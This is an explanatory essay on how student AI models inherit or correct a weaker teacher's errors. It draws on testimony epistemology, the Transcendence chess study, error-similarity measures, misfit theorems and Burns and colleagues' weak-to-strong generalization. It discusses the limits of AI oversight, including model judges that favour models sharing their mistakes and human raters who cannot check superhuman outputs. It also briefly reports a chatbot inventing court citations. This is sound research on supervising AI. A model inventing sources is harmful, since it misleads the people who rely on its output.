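The missing speaker does matter for tracing mistakes. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an online essay, imagines that David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on Eve, David needs to know that, and he can ask them. A user can ask a student model where it got an answer, but can't rely on the reply. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that training will preserve general patterns in text better than it preserves sources, or reasons for doubting them. A student could therefore inherit a teacher's error without the information needed to trace or question it.

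### Reliability, and the teacher as an instrument

Theories based on reliability apply more easily to student models. Testimonial reliabilism holds that a hearer's belief is justified by the reliability of the processes that produce it. These include the speaker's production of the statement and the hearer's handling of it, which correspond to the teacher's labelling and the student's training. Graham's information-based account also applies, since we can ask whether a student would have given the same answer if that answer had been false.

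An objection to reliabilism also applies to student models. Rebecca, who is reliable, tells you that traffic is bad on one highway, and Umar, who isn't, tells you that another is clear. You have no reason to trust one more than the other, so it seems odd that some versions of reliabilism imply you are justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. Similarly, a developer who mixes labels from a good teacher and a bad one may produce a student that is reliable about one subject and not another, but this difference doesn't help a user who can't tell which subject is which.

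The dispute over whether hearers need positive reasons for trust becomes a question about whether the developer needs them. The developer can choose not to use a teacher, whereas the student has no way to reject the labels it is trained on.

Perhaps, then, a student treats the teacher's outputs as evidence, the way we treat readings from an instrument. Almotahari borrows Edward Craig's distinction between informants, who tell us things, and indicators, from which we can work things out. But using an instrument's readings as evidence requires some idea of its accuracy, and Magnus argues that no single figure describes a chatbot's accuracy, which varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the latest update.

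Training on a teacher's outputs is very different from reading an instrument. Suppose a teacher answers every leap-year question backwards. Someone who knows a few leap years could spot the reversal and recover the correct answer every time. A student trained to match the teacher will learn the reversal and get every question wrong, because training rewards it for reproducing the teacher's answers whether or not they are true. The student can still average out the teacher's random errors, much as a scientist averages repeated measurements. It is like a listener who keeps a careful count of what a speaker says but can never revise the assumption that the speaker is usually right.

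### What a student learns from a consistent liar

Bertha, the speaker in Lackey's Consistent Liar case, sees a deer, mistakes it for a horse, and then lies by saying she saw a deer. As Graham and Bachman recount the case, a brain lesion made her lie about the wild animals she saw. A surgeon who couldn't repair it secretly created a second lesion, which makes her misperceive the animals in a pattern that exactly cancels the lies.

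A student trained on Bertha's reports would name the animals correctly, because her false beliefs never appear in its training data. So a student can be right about something its teacher represents wrongly, provided that the outputs it learns from are right. But some forms of distillation also train the student to match the teacher's internal activations. If a teacher model had Bertha's two faults, a student trained this way might acquire the false belief along with the correct report.

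Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book, objects that her theory separates being a reliable believer from being a reliable testifier. This separation is useful for models because a developer who has only a model's written answers can test only those answers, not the model's beliefs.

But Bertha's reliability is fragile. Her faults cancel when she names animals, but if a hearer asked whether the animal could carry a rider, she might answer with a horse in mind. Similarly, a student could learn correct answers to one kind of question from a teacher that would get closely related questions wrong.

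Her reliability came from the surgeon, who could make her errors cancel only by knowing which animals she would confuse. Graham and Bachman think the case challenges Burge's idea that the necessary knowledge is spread along the chain of speakers. The challenge is weaker if the chain includes the surgeon.

### Transmitting culture and seeking truth

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue in *Imitation versus Innovation* that large models are not intelligent agents but cultural technologies that, like writing, print and libraries, pass information from one group of people to another. The title of the later journal version also contrasts transmission with truth. In an article from the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik distinguishes imitation (learning what others already know) from innovation (discovering something new about the world). She says four-year-olds are very good at thinking of something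 new and large models are "terrible" at it. Such a judgement can go out of date, which Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik acknowledge by including "yet" in the paper's subtitle.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reduces language models to reliable transmission mechanisms, on the grounds that they can generalise from data but can't justify what they produce. Models may be unable to justify their outputs, but that doesn't show that they can only pass on what they received. The leap-year student can't justify its answers either, yet it answers correctly where its teacher was wrong.

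Magnus thinks the comparison with libraries is too generous, because it presupposes that a chatbot's output could be worth believing. A library keeps a quotation attached to its source, whereas a chatbot can invent both. In 2023, for example, a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, accept that new text from a model can derive its meaning from the human text behind it, just as a copy does. They find new reference harder to explain this way, as when a model coins a name for something and goes on using it. They argue that crediting the model with beliefs, desires and intentions explains this more simply than an elaborate version of the library view. The argument depends on interpretationism, roughly the view that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that beliefs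 would best explain.

A student's reliability depends mostly on whether corrections reach it. Reynolds points out that propaganda can leave traces in a model as lasting as those left by scientific measurement. Text that people have repeatedly corrected against the facts gives a model's answers some inherited support, but only if the effects of those corrections survive training. Training against a proof checker or software tests adds corrections that don't come from imitating anyone. Imitation and truth-seeking can therefore both contribute to the same model. Reynolds adds that the checker stops correcting the model once training ends, unless the deployed system can still use it.

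### Three versions of the transmission view

Testing the transmission view on models requires restating it in terms of right answers. In the strictest version, a student gets a question right only if its teacher did. We can test this by counting the questions that the student gets right and the teacher gets wrong.

A student can correct some of its teacher's mistakes and still be less reliable than the teacher. Suppose a teacher gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and a student copies its answers but reverses one in ten at random. On average, the student corrects 20 of the teacher's mistakes by chance but gets 80 questions wrong that the teacher got right. It therefore scores 74%, compared with the teacher's 80%.

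According to the skill version, a student is no more reliable than its teacher over a given set of questions. The leap-year student is a counterexample, since it scores 100% and its teacher scores 80%, and Burns and colleagues found real students that outperformed their teachers. Any student that outscores its teacher is also a counterexample to the answer version, because it must be right on at least one question the teacher got wrong. The comparison depends on how the teacher is questioned, since taking a majority vote over repeated answers could bring the teacher that slips at random close to 100% too.

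The chain version compares the student with everything that went into it. Under this version, any gain in reliability comes from the data, prior knowledge, checks or computation. A student can be more reliable than its teacher without contradicting this, because the teacher is only one part of the chain. For example, the teacher that made random mistakes already followed the true calendar rule, and its student improved on it by combining many labels and settling on a simple rule.

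Human groups do something similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a United Nations commission whose report might combine population trends from North, Central and South America. No member would know the combined claim before the report came out, but each part of it would already have support from someone's research.

Part of the chain version is a theorem. If the trained student S is connected to the true calendar rule X only through the teacher's labels L, then I(X;S) ≤ I(X;L) by the data-processing inequality from information theory, where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. So the student can't contain more information about the rule than the labels do. This doesn't limit its accuracy to 80%, because a thousand labels together carry far more information about the rule than one label does. Pretraining or an outside check can add information about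 the rule that the labels lack.

Computation is on the list even though it adds no information in this sense. The rules of arithmetic already determine the product of two large numbers, but a student that works it out will be right more often than a teacher that guesses.

The chain version could be made to explain any improvement, because someone can always point to an ingredient afterwards and call it the source. Reynolds identifies the same problem in explanations that count whatever helped as usable information, and proposes stating the explanation in advance and testing it on new cases. Here, that means naming the suspected source, removing it and seeing whether the gain disappears. If a lookup table that only stores the labels replaces the leap-year student, accuracy on the original questions falls back to 80%, so the gain depended on the student's tendency to find a rule.

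The remaining possibility is luck. If Bertha's second lesion had been an accident, her reports would be just as reliable, but no one's knowledge would explain why her errors cancelled. Similarly, a student's random starting parameters might happen to favour the right rule. Developers can check for this by retraining the student from different starting parameters, since a lucky gain shouldn't keep recurring. If the gain did keep recurring after they had removed every source on the list, that would refute the chain version.

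## Which of a teacher's errors a student takes over

A student can outscore its teacher only if it doesn't learn some of the teacher's errors. In the leap-year example, the student didn't learn the random slips, because they followed no pattern, but it did learn the every-fourth-year rule. A student can also avoid an error that its teacher makes every time, if it has no way of expressing that error. Small examples show how both effects work, and why nobody can predict how much a student will gain from its teacher's outputs alone.

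### Averaging over many teachers

Suppose five teachers answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 31%, where 10 is the number of ways to pick three teachers out of five. The chance of exactly four is 36% and of all five 17%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five fail on the same questions, they always give the same answer, and the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single teacher.

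Real teachers usually fall in between. Suppose all five get the same 15% of questions wrong and err independently on the rest, so that each still scores 70% overall. Their majority is then right about 81% of the time, not much worse than with full independence. The shared mistakes matter more as the number of teachers grows. The majority of a thousand fully independent teachers would almost always be right, but with these shared mistakes it could be right at most 85% of the time. A developer who tests a small panel may therefore see little sign of the errors that limit a large one.

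Training a student on a mixture of teachers can produce this kind of vote. If a randomly chosen teacher labels each question, the student that fits the labels best assigns each answer the average of the teachers' probabilities for it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that this alone never makes a student better than its best teacher. A student that draws its answers at random from those probabilities is right as often as its teachers are on average, which can't be more often than the best teacher. To do better, the student has to favour its most probable answers. Developers control this with a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1 the model draws from its probabilities unchanged, and near zero it almost always gives the most probable answer, which is the one that would win the teachers' vote.

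Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They took about a billion human games from the website Lichess, kept only those of players rated below a certain ceiling, and trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels. The models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A player rated 1500 would normally take roughly 95% of the points from one rated 1000.

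A third model, with a ceiling of 1500, did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that someone rated 1000 plays roughly like a 1500 player who makes random blunders, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random blunders. In support, they found that players' moves in the same position varied less as the ceiling rose. The evidence is thin because it comes from three models and covers only positions that recur often, but it is consistent with the fact that a vote doesn't remove weaknesses the players share.

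Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding bad mistakes at critical moments. Zhang and colleagues stress that this only removes errors and is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. But after about 15 moves almost every chess game is unique, so the student can't be tallying what many players did in the same position. It has to contribute something itself, by treating similar positions alike.

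In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed this up using facts instead of chess moves, which let them control what each teacher knew. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with invented ones. Then they simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. After learning from 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2, a small language model, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

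On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among teachers this poor would have been less accurate than a single teacher. If five independent teachers are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time. But a question such as where somebody was born has many possible answers. About 20 of the 100 experts agree on the correct one, while the other 80 spread their votes over many wrong ones.

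If those 80 experts shared a misconception, they would easily win the vote. Abreu and colleagues point out that the student can still learn the correct answer if people write more about subjects they understand. If 90 people have the same false belief about a point of law and mention it once each, while ten lawyers get it right and write about it ten times each, the training data contains 100 correct statements and 90 false ones. In the simulations, students with enough experts to learn from got nearly everything right, even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. This worked because the simulated experts mostly kept to what they knew, which real writers don't always do.

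Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know which town a person comes from, and another which country the town is in. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with about 20% for guessing from simple patterns in the data. When it wrote out the intermediate step first, it got more than 60% right. Here the student is in much the same position as Bill in the story of the library twins, who had to combine Susan's report with his own observation.

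### How alike different models' mistakes are

The benefit of using several models as teachers depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score:

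similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were independent. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. By chance they would both be right on 64% of them and both wrong on 4%, and so agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A score of zero means they agree no more than independent models would. The full version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

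Goel and colleagues applied the score to 130 models and two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but its cause is unclear. All the models predate February 2025, and free-text answers might show a different pattern. Still, a developer who polls five leading models should expect less benefit than if the models made their errors independently.

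A model is also a poor judge of another model that makes the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A judge that shares an error the student has inherited will mark it correct.

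The same score can compare a teacher with its student. Across 12 pairs of language models and 15 tasks, students gained more from a weaker teacher when the two models' mistakes were less alike before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 once Goel and colleagues allowed for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, so much of the apparent effect may come from that difference. Of the questions that the teacher got wrong but the student got right when trained on true labels, the student still answered 72% correctly after training on the teacher's labels. It had only one teacher, so a vote among teachers can't explain why it avoided most of these mistakes.

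### Errors the student cannot express

Suppose the task is to estimate the rent of a flat from three facts. Let u be +1 if the flat is central and −1 if it isn't, z be +1 for an upper floor and −1 for a lower one, and v be +1 for a main road and −1 for a side street. Each value is equally likely, and the three facts are independent. The true rent, measured from the average, is 2u + z.

A teacher estimates the rent as 2u + 2z + 3v. It gives too much weight to the floor (z) and some weight to the road (v), which doesn't affect the rent, so its error is z + 3v. Its mean squared error is 1 + 9 = 10, because the cross term 6zv averages out to zero. A student trains on many of these estimates but has no information about the road, so its formula can contain only u and z. The best fit is 2u + 2z. Its error is z, so its mean squared error is 1.

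The teacher made two mistakes, one about the floor and one about the road, and made each one the same way every time. The student could express only one of these mistakes, so it inherited that one in full and did not inherit the other.

A student's limits can also do harm. Suppose the road does matter, so that the true rent is 2u + z + 2v, and the teacher makes the same errors as before. The teacher's estimate is now 2u + 2z + 5v, and the student again learns 2u + 2z. The student's error is z − 2v, with a squared error of 5. This is still half the teacher's squared error of 10, but the gain is 5 instead of 9 because the student has dropped the road's true effect along with the teacher's exaggeration of it.

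Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the general rule. Call the truth f and the teacher's error e, so that the teacher's output is f + e. Let P be the operation that turns any function into the nearest one the student can express, and Q the part that this leaves out. The student learns P(f + e), so its own error is Pe − Qf. These two pieces are at right angles to each other in the geometry of squared error, which means that their squared sizes simply add up:

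- the teacher's squared error is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²
- the student's squared error is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖²
- the gain from training the student is therefore ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖²

Here Pe is the part of the teacher's error that the student inherits, and Qe is the part it drops. The last term, ‖Qf‖², is the error the student would make even if it trained on true labels. In the second rent example, the dropped part is 3v and the student's unavoidable error is 2v, so the gain is 9 − 4 = 5.

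A teacher's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to its usefulness. A teacher with an error of 3z + v has the same squared error as the first teacher, 10, but it would pass on 9 of that to this student, whereas the first passed on 1. When Li and Cai simulated teachers whose errors had this kind of structure, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when errors spread evenly in all directions.

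The same applies to averaging several teachers' labels. Only the errors that the student can express need to cancel out. This student learns nothing about main roads from the labels, so if two teachers constantly disagree about roads but make the same mistake about floors, the second teacher adds nothing.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur had already proved a closely related result in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They showed that the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the teacher's. A developer can measure the misfit without true labels. In the first rent example, student and teacher differ by 3v, so the misfit is 9, which is exactly how much the error falls.

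The theorem assumes that the student can express the truth and that the functions it can express form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem in which the teacher, the trained student and the truth are three points, and squared error is the squared distance between them. The student is the point in the set nearest to the teacher, and the truth is also in the set. The angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step from the student towards the truth would reach a point in the set that is nearer to the teacher. The squared distance from the teacher to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

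Charikar and colleagues tested this by predicting properties such as solubility for three collections of molecules. The student was a 12-layer network with extensive pretraining, and the teachers were two-layer networks with very little. The student's gains over its teachers closely tracked the misfit. For one collection, they compared eight teachers by subtracting the misfit from each teacher's error. The teacher with the smallest result, 0.90, also had the best student, although that student's actual error was 1.07. Choosing a teacher this way still requires some true labels, because they are needed to measure the teacher's error.

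A large misfit can also mean that the student is less accurate than its teacher. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles so that the better model taught the worse one, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. The same happened when they kept the larger network as the student but pretrained both networks on little data, because the simpler network then learned more useful features. The second rent example breaks the rule less severely. Student and teacher differ by 5v, a misfit of 25, but the error falls by only 5.

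These results concern numerical estimates. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the link between misfit and gain to classification with the logarithmic penalty. It also relaxes the convexity requirement by letting the student combine several strong models. This adds an error term that approaches zero as the number of models grows.

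Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, take another approach to classification, arguing that a student may be unable to copy its teacher's mistakes without also contradicting the teacher where it is right. Their teacher was a crude rule for judging film reviews. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier that used a pretrained language model's numerical summaries of the reviews.

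| Type of review | Teacher's error where it gave a label | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error where the teacher gave no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes about negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. It did much better than guessing on reviews the teacher had left unlabelled. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

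Suppose a teacher labels a review that complains of "an incredible waste of money" as positive, but correctly labels many similar reviews that contain "horrible" instead. A student that gives similar answers to similar texts can't match all of these labels, so it tends to go with the more common one, negative, which corrects the teacher's error. A student that only counted words could match the teacher perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", but it would learn nothing about other reviews.

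Lang and colleagues use this to bound the student's error. Let α be the teacher's error rate on a class of reviews, d the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher's labels, and c a measure of how closely the mislabelled reviews connect to the correctly labelled ones. If c is 0.85, any group containing 20% of the correctly labelled reviews has paraphrases among roughly 17% or more of the mislabelled ones. If paraphrasing a review never changes the student's answer, and d is not too large, the student's error is at most d + α(1 − 1.5c).

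For negative reviews, c was about 0.85 and d was 12%, so the upper bound on the student's error was about 9%, below the teacher's 11%. A tighter version of the bound gives 5%. For positive reviews, c was about 0.50 and d was 29%, and the bound was 37%, above the teacher's 33%. The theory therefore correctly identified the class on which the student would improve. But the researchers needed true labels to estimate c, and their search for its worst case could have missed it, so the estimates may be too favourable.

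A student's limits may not prevent it from learning its teacher's errors. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) analyse a case in which teacher and student use the same family of linear functions, so the student can express every mistake the teacher makes. As with the two leap-year teachers, noise averages out given enough labels, but the student inherits any bias. Keeping the student close to its pretrained state reduces the inherited bias but preserves more of the student's original error on the task, so no degree of closeness removes both.

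They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on answers that a weaker model, Falcon 7B, had written in the style of a pirate. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original GPT-3.5 suggested "conduct" and "construct", while the fine-tuned version only repeated the task in pirate dialect, as an instruction to the user. One example is weak evidence, but here the student lost an ability it already had while learning to imitate its teacher.

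### When fewer labels are better

A shortage of data can limit a student much as missing information does. In Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the teacher and student are linear models with the same number of parameters, p, and the same training rule. The teacher learns from noisy true labels, and the student then learns from the teacher's answers to m new questions. If m is at least p, these answers determine every parameter and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. If m is smaller, many parameter settings fit the answers equally well, and the training rule picks the one with the smallest overall size. The student therefore keeps only the part of the teacher's parameters that lies in the m dimensions its questions cover.

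In most real data, the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. The student tends to keep what the teacher learned about directions with a lot of variation and to lose the rest. Noise often dominates what the teacher learned about directions with little variation, so the student can lose more error than truth. When the inputs vary equally in every direction, the student loses truth and error in equal proportion and gains nothing.

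The best number of labels depends on how quickly the variation falls off from one direction to the next. Zeinalpour and Najafi work this out for very large models and noisy data. When the variation falls off slowly, a student outperforms its teacher with any number of labels that is a fixed fraction of p. When it falls off faster, the number must also exceed a threshold, because a student with too few labels loses too much of the truth. A student therefore doesn't need more capacity than its teacher to outperform it.

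The leap-year student needed many labels to average away its teacher's errors, which worked because the teacher erred independently on each question. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's model, extra labels can do harm because the noise entered once, during the teacher's own training, and became a fixed part of its answers. More labels only help the student copy that noise more exactly. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that Busbridge and colleagues found something similar in a large 2025 study of distillation between language models, in which too many labels from a weaker teacher eventually wiped out the student's advantage.

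### What the teacher's outputs cannot show

Every fourth year is a leap year in the Julian calendar, so a teacher that labels 1900 a leap year could be following that calendar correctly or misapplying the Gregorian rule. Its labels would be the same in both cases, and nobody could tell from them whether its rule was a mistake.

Li and Cai give an example in which this ambiguity makes it impossible to decide whether to train a student at all. It uses three random signs, u, z and v, which can stand for the same three facts about flats as before. Teacher 1 estimates the rent as 2u + z + v, and teacher 2 as −2u + z − v. The student again has no information about the road, so it learns 2u + z from teacher 1 and −2u + z from teacher 2.

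In a hypothetical city A, tenants pay more to be central and on a main road, and the true rent is ½u + v. In city B, they pay less for both, and the true rent is −½u − v. Here are the average squared errors.

| City and teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Effect of training the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A, teacher 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | worse by 1 |
| City A, teacher 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 | better by 3 |
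| City B, teacher 1 | 11.25 | 8.25 | better by 3 |
| City B, teacher 2 | 3.25 | 4.25 | worse by 1 |

In city A, teacher 1 is off by 1.5u + z, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its main-road term happens to be exactly right there. Its student drops that term, so the student is off by 1.5u + z − v and the error rises to 4.25. In city B, the same teacher is off by 2.5u + z + 2v, so its error is 6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25. Dropping the main-road term there removes part of the teacher's mistake, so the student is off by 2.5u + z + v and the error falls to 8.25.

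Even if a developer collected data on a million flats without their rents, got both teachers' estimates for all of them and trained both students, the numbers would be exactly the same in either city. The misfit doesn't help, because it equals 1 in every row of the table. Any rule for deciding whether to replace teacher 1 with its student therefore gives the same answer in both cities and is wrong in one of them. Tossing a coin would be wrong half the time in each city, and no method that uses only the outputs can guarantee a lower error rate in both.

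The developer could also mix the two teachers' labels. The best mixture gives teacher 1 a weight of 5/8 in city A and 3/8 in city B, and the student's error is then 2 in either city. Using the other city's mixture raises the error to 3. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both cities, so they are a sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know which city it is.

The same difficulty can arise with any number of teachers. Adding a function to the truth and subtracting it from every teacher's error leaves all their outputs unchanged, so a developer who compares teachers can learn how their errors differ but not what error they have in common. If more capable models share more of their mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found, comparing them will reveal less and less of what is wrong.

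The developer can tell the two cities apart with a clean label, meaning a true answer that doesn't come from the teachers. A single accurate one would be enough, because a central flat on a main road rents for 1.5 above the average in city A and 1.5 below it in city B. Real problems are harder, since clean labels can be noisy and there are more than two possible truths. Even so, the developer doesn't need to learn the whole truth to estimate the gain from training the student. For teacher 1, that gain is 1 − 2k, where k is the average of the true rent multiplied by v. The developer can estimate k, which is +1 in city A and −1 in city B, from a random sample of clean labels.

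Closer decisions require more labels. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number needed to tell whether it is positive or negative. For choosing a mixture of teachers, Li and Cai show that the expected loss from an imperfect choice is at most proportional to the number of teachers divided by the number of clean labels. This bound doesn't depend on the student's size. In their simulations, about 750 clean labels were enough to make 256 unrelated decisions with a 10% chance of at least one mistake, while about 110 were enough when the decisions were all duplicates.

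Random sampling can miss rare cases. If a type of flat makes up 1% of the market, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the developer learns nothing about errors confined to that type. A developer who knows exactly how the teachers learned can do with fewer clean labels, because if a teacher was fitted to true data by a known statistical method, the developer can recover part of the truth from its answers. But nobody has equations that describe so exactly how a large language model learned.

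Li and Cai's exact formulas apply to squared error and to students whose predictions are linear in their training labels, as when a developer trains only the final layer of a network with a fixed penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts many layers at once and isn't linear in this way, and all their experiments are simulations. The sizes of the gains and the numbers of labels may therefore be quite different for language models. The need for some outside information is more general, because the same teacher outputs can be consistent with two different truths, however the student learns from them.

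## Strong students trained by weaker teachers

The exact formulas for inherited error don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a large language model, so only experiments can show what such a student does with a weaker teacher's labels. Most of these experiments follow a design that Burns and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2023 to study a future problem. Developers shape chatbots largely by having people rate their answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, raters may not be able to tell whether it does what the user wanted or is even safe to run.

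Burns and colleagues had no superhuman model to study, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model. In this setup, called weak-to-strong training, a more capable model learns from the labels of a less capable one.

### Measuring the gap

The design needs three trained models. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels to make the weak teacher, which then labels a fresh set of examples. They fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels alone to make the strong student. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. This copy is the ceiling, meant to show how well the large model can do the task. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

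PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from image recognition. The teacher, an old image classifier named AlexNet, labelled 54.9% of the test images correctly. A stronger model scored 66.8% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.5% when trained on true labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 11.9 of the 19.6 percentage points between the teacher and the model trained on true labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 61%.

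A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it is worse. Because PGR is a ratio, it can make a small difference look large. In Jeon and colleagues' test on Amazon reviews, the teacher scored 69.7%, the student 70.2% and the ceiling 71.3%, so a gain of half a percentage point gave a PGR of 31%. A student with a PGR of 100% can still be unreliable, because the ceiling may be low.

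### Language, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The researchers tested the models on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on chess puzzles that asked for the best first move, and on reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot answers a human rater would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train the chatbot.

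| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student with the same teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20% even at very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% at some narrow gaps | PGR fell |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

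Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting. But in reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, they closed only about a tenth of the gap between their teachers and the same strong models trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new methods. They could not explain why the results for language tasks and reward modelling differed.

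### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning penalises a student for departing from its teacher's label even when the student is right. Burns and colleagues added a second term, called the confidence loss, to the penalty. It encourages the student to be confident in its own answer whether or not that answer matches the teacher's label.

Suppose the two terms count equally, the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 70%, and the student leans towards "no". Training on the teacher's label alone would move the student's probability for "no" towards 30%. If the second term treats the student's own "no" as a label with a probability of 100%, the combined target is the average of 30% and 100%, which is 65%, so the student keeps its answer.

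With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and it lowered performance on some datasets. These mixed results make sense because the confidence loss adds no information about the truth. It helps when the student is right more often than its teacher on the questions where they disagree, but it also strengthens any misconception the student holds confidently.

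Burns and colleagues tried smaller steps for chess, where wide gaps between teacher and student were the problem. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models before the final student. This raised PGR substantially for large students. The same procedure helped only a little on language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

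An extra training stage did help with reward modelling. The student first learned to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without seeing which answers people had preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. PGR reached 30–40% when the researchers also used true labels to stop training at the best moment, but a developer without such labels couldn't do this.

### How much the student imitates

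A student that matched its teacher on every possible question would make all the same mistakes, so its accuracy would equal the teacher's and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues expect ordinary fine-tuning to produce such a student if the supply of labels is unlimited. Each of their teachers was a fixed network that always gave the same label to the same question, unlike the first leap-year teacher, which made mistakes at random. In principle, a student could therefore learn even the network's oddest mistakes. The student's gains over its teacher depend on training not fully achieving its objective of matching the teacher's labels.

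When students were much stronger than their teachers, the students' accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell well before they had gone through the data once. Since they had seen each example at most once, they were overfitting to the teachers' errors rather than memorising repeated examples. On language questions, stopping training when accuracy on true labels peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 points. Choosing the stopping point by the teacher's labels, which are normally all a developer has, captured only about 5 of those points.

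Agreement between student and teacher measures imitation more directly. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a student agrees with it on 80%. They must both be wrong on at least 10% of the questions, so the student shares at least a third of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students trained in the ordinary way consistently agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right.

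Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when data is limited. The confidence loss reduced the copying further. In a few settings, the student matched the true answers better than it matched the labels it had trained on.

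### Drawing out what the student already knows

Burns and colleagues explain these results by saying that the teacher doesn't need to teach the student anything new. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether code does what someone asked. The labels only have to elicit that knowledge by showing the model which question to answer.

If this is right, other ways of showing a model the task should work too. On seven of the language tasks, the researchers put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Small models did badly, but the largest often did almost as well as their fine-tuned versions. Five examples can't teach a model much about ethics or common sense, so the largest models must already have had most of the ability.

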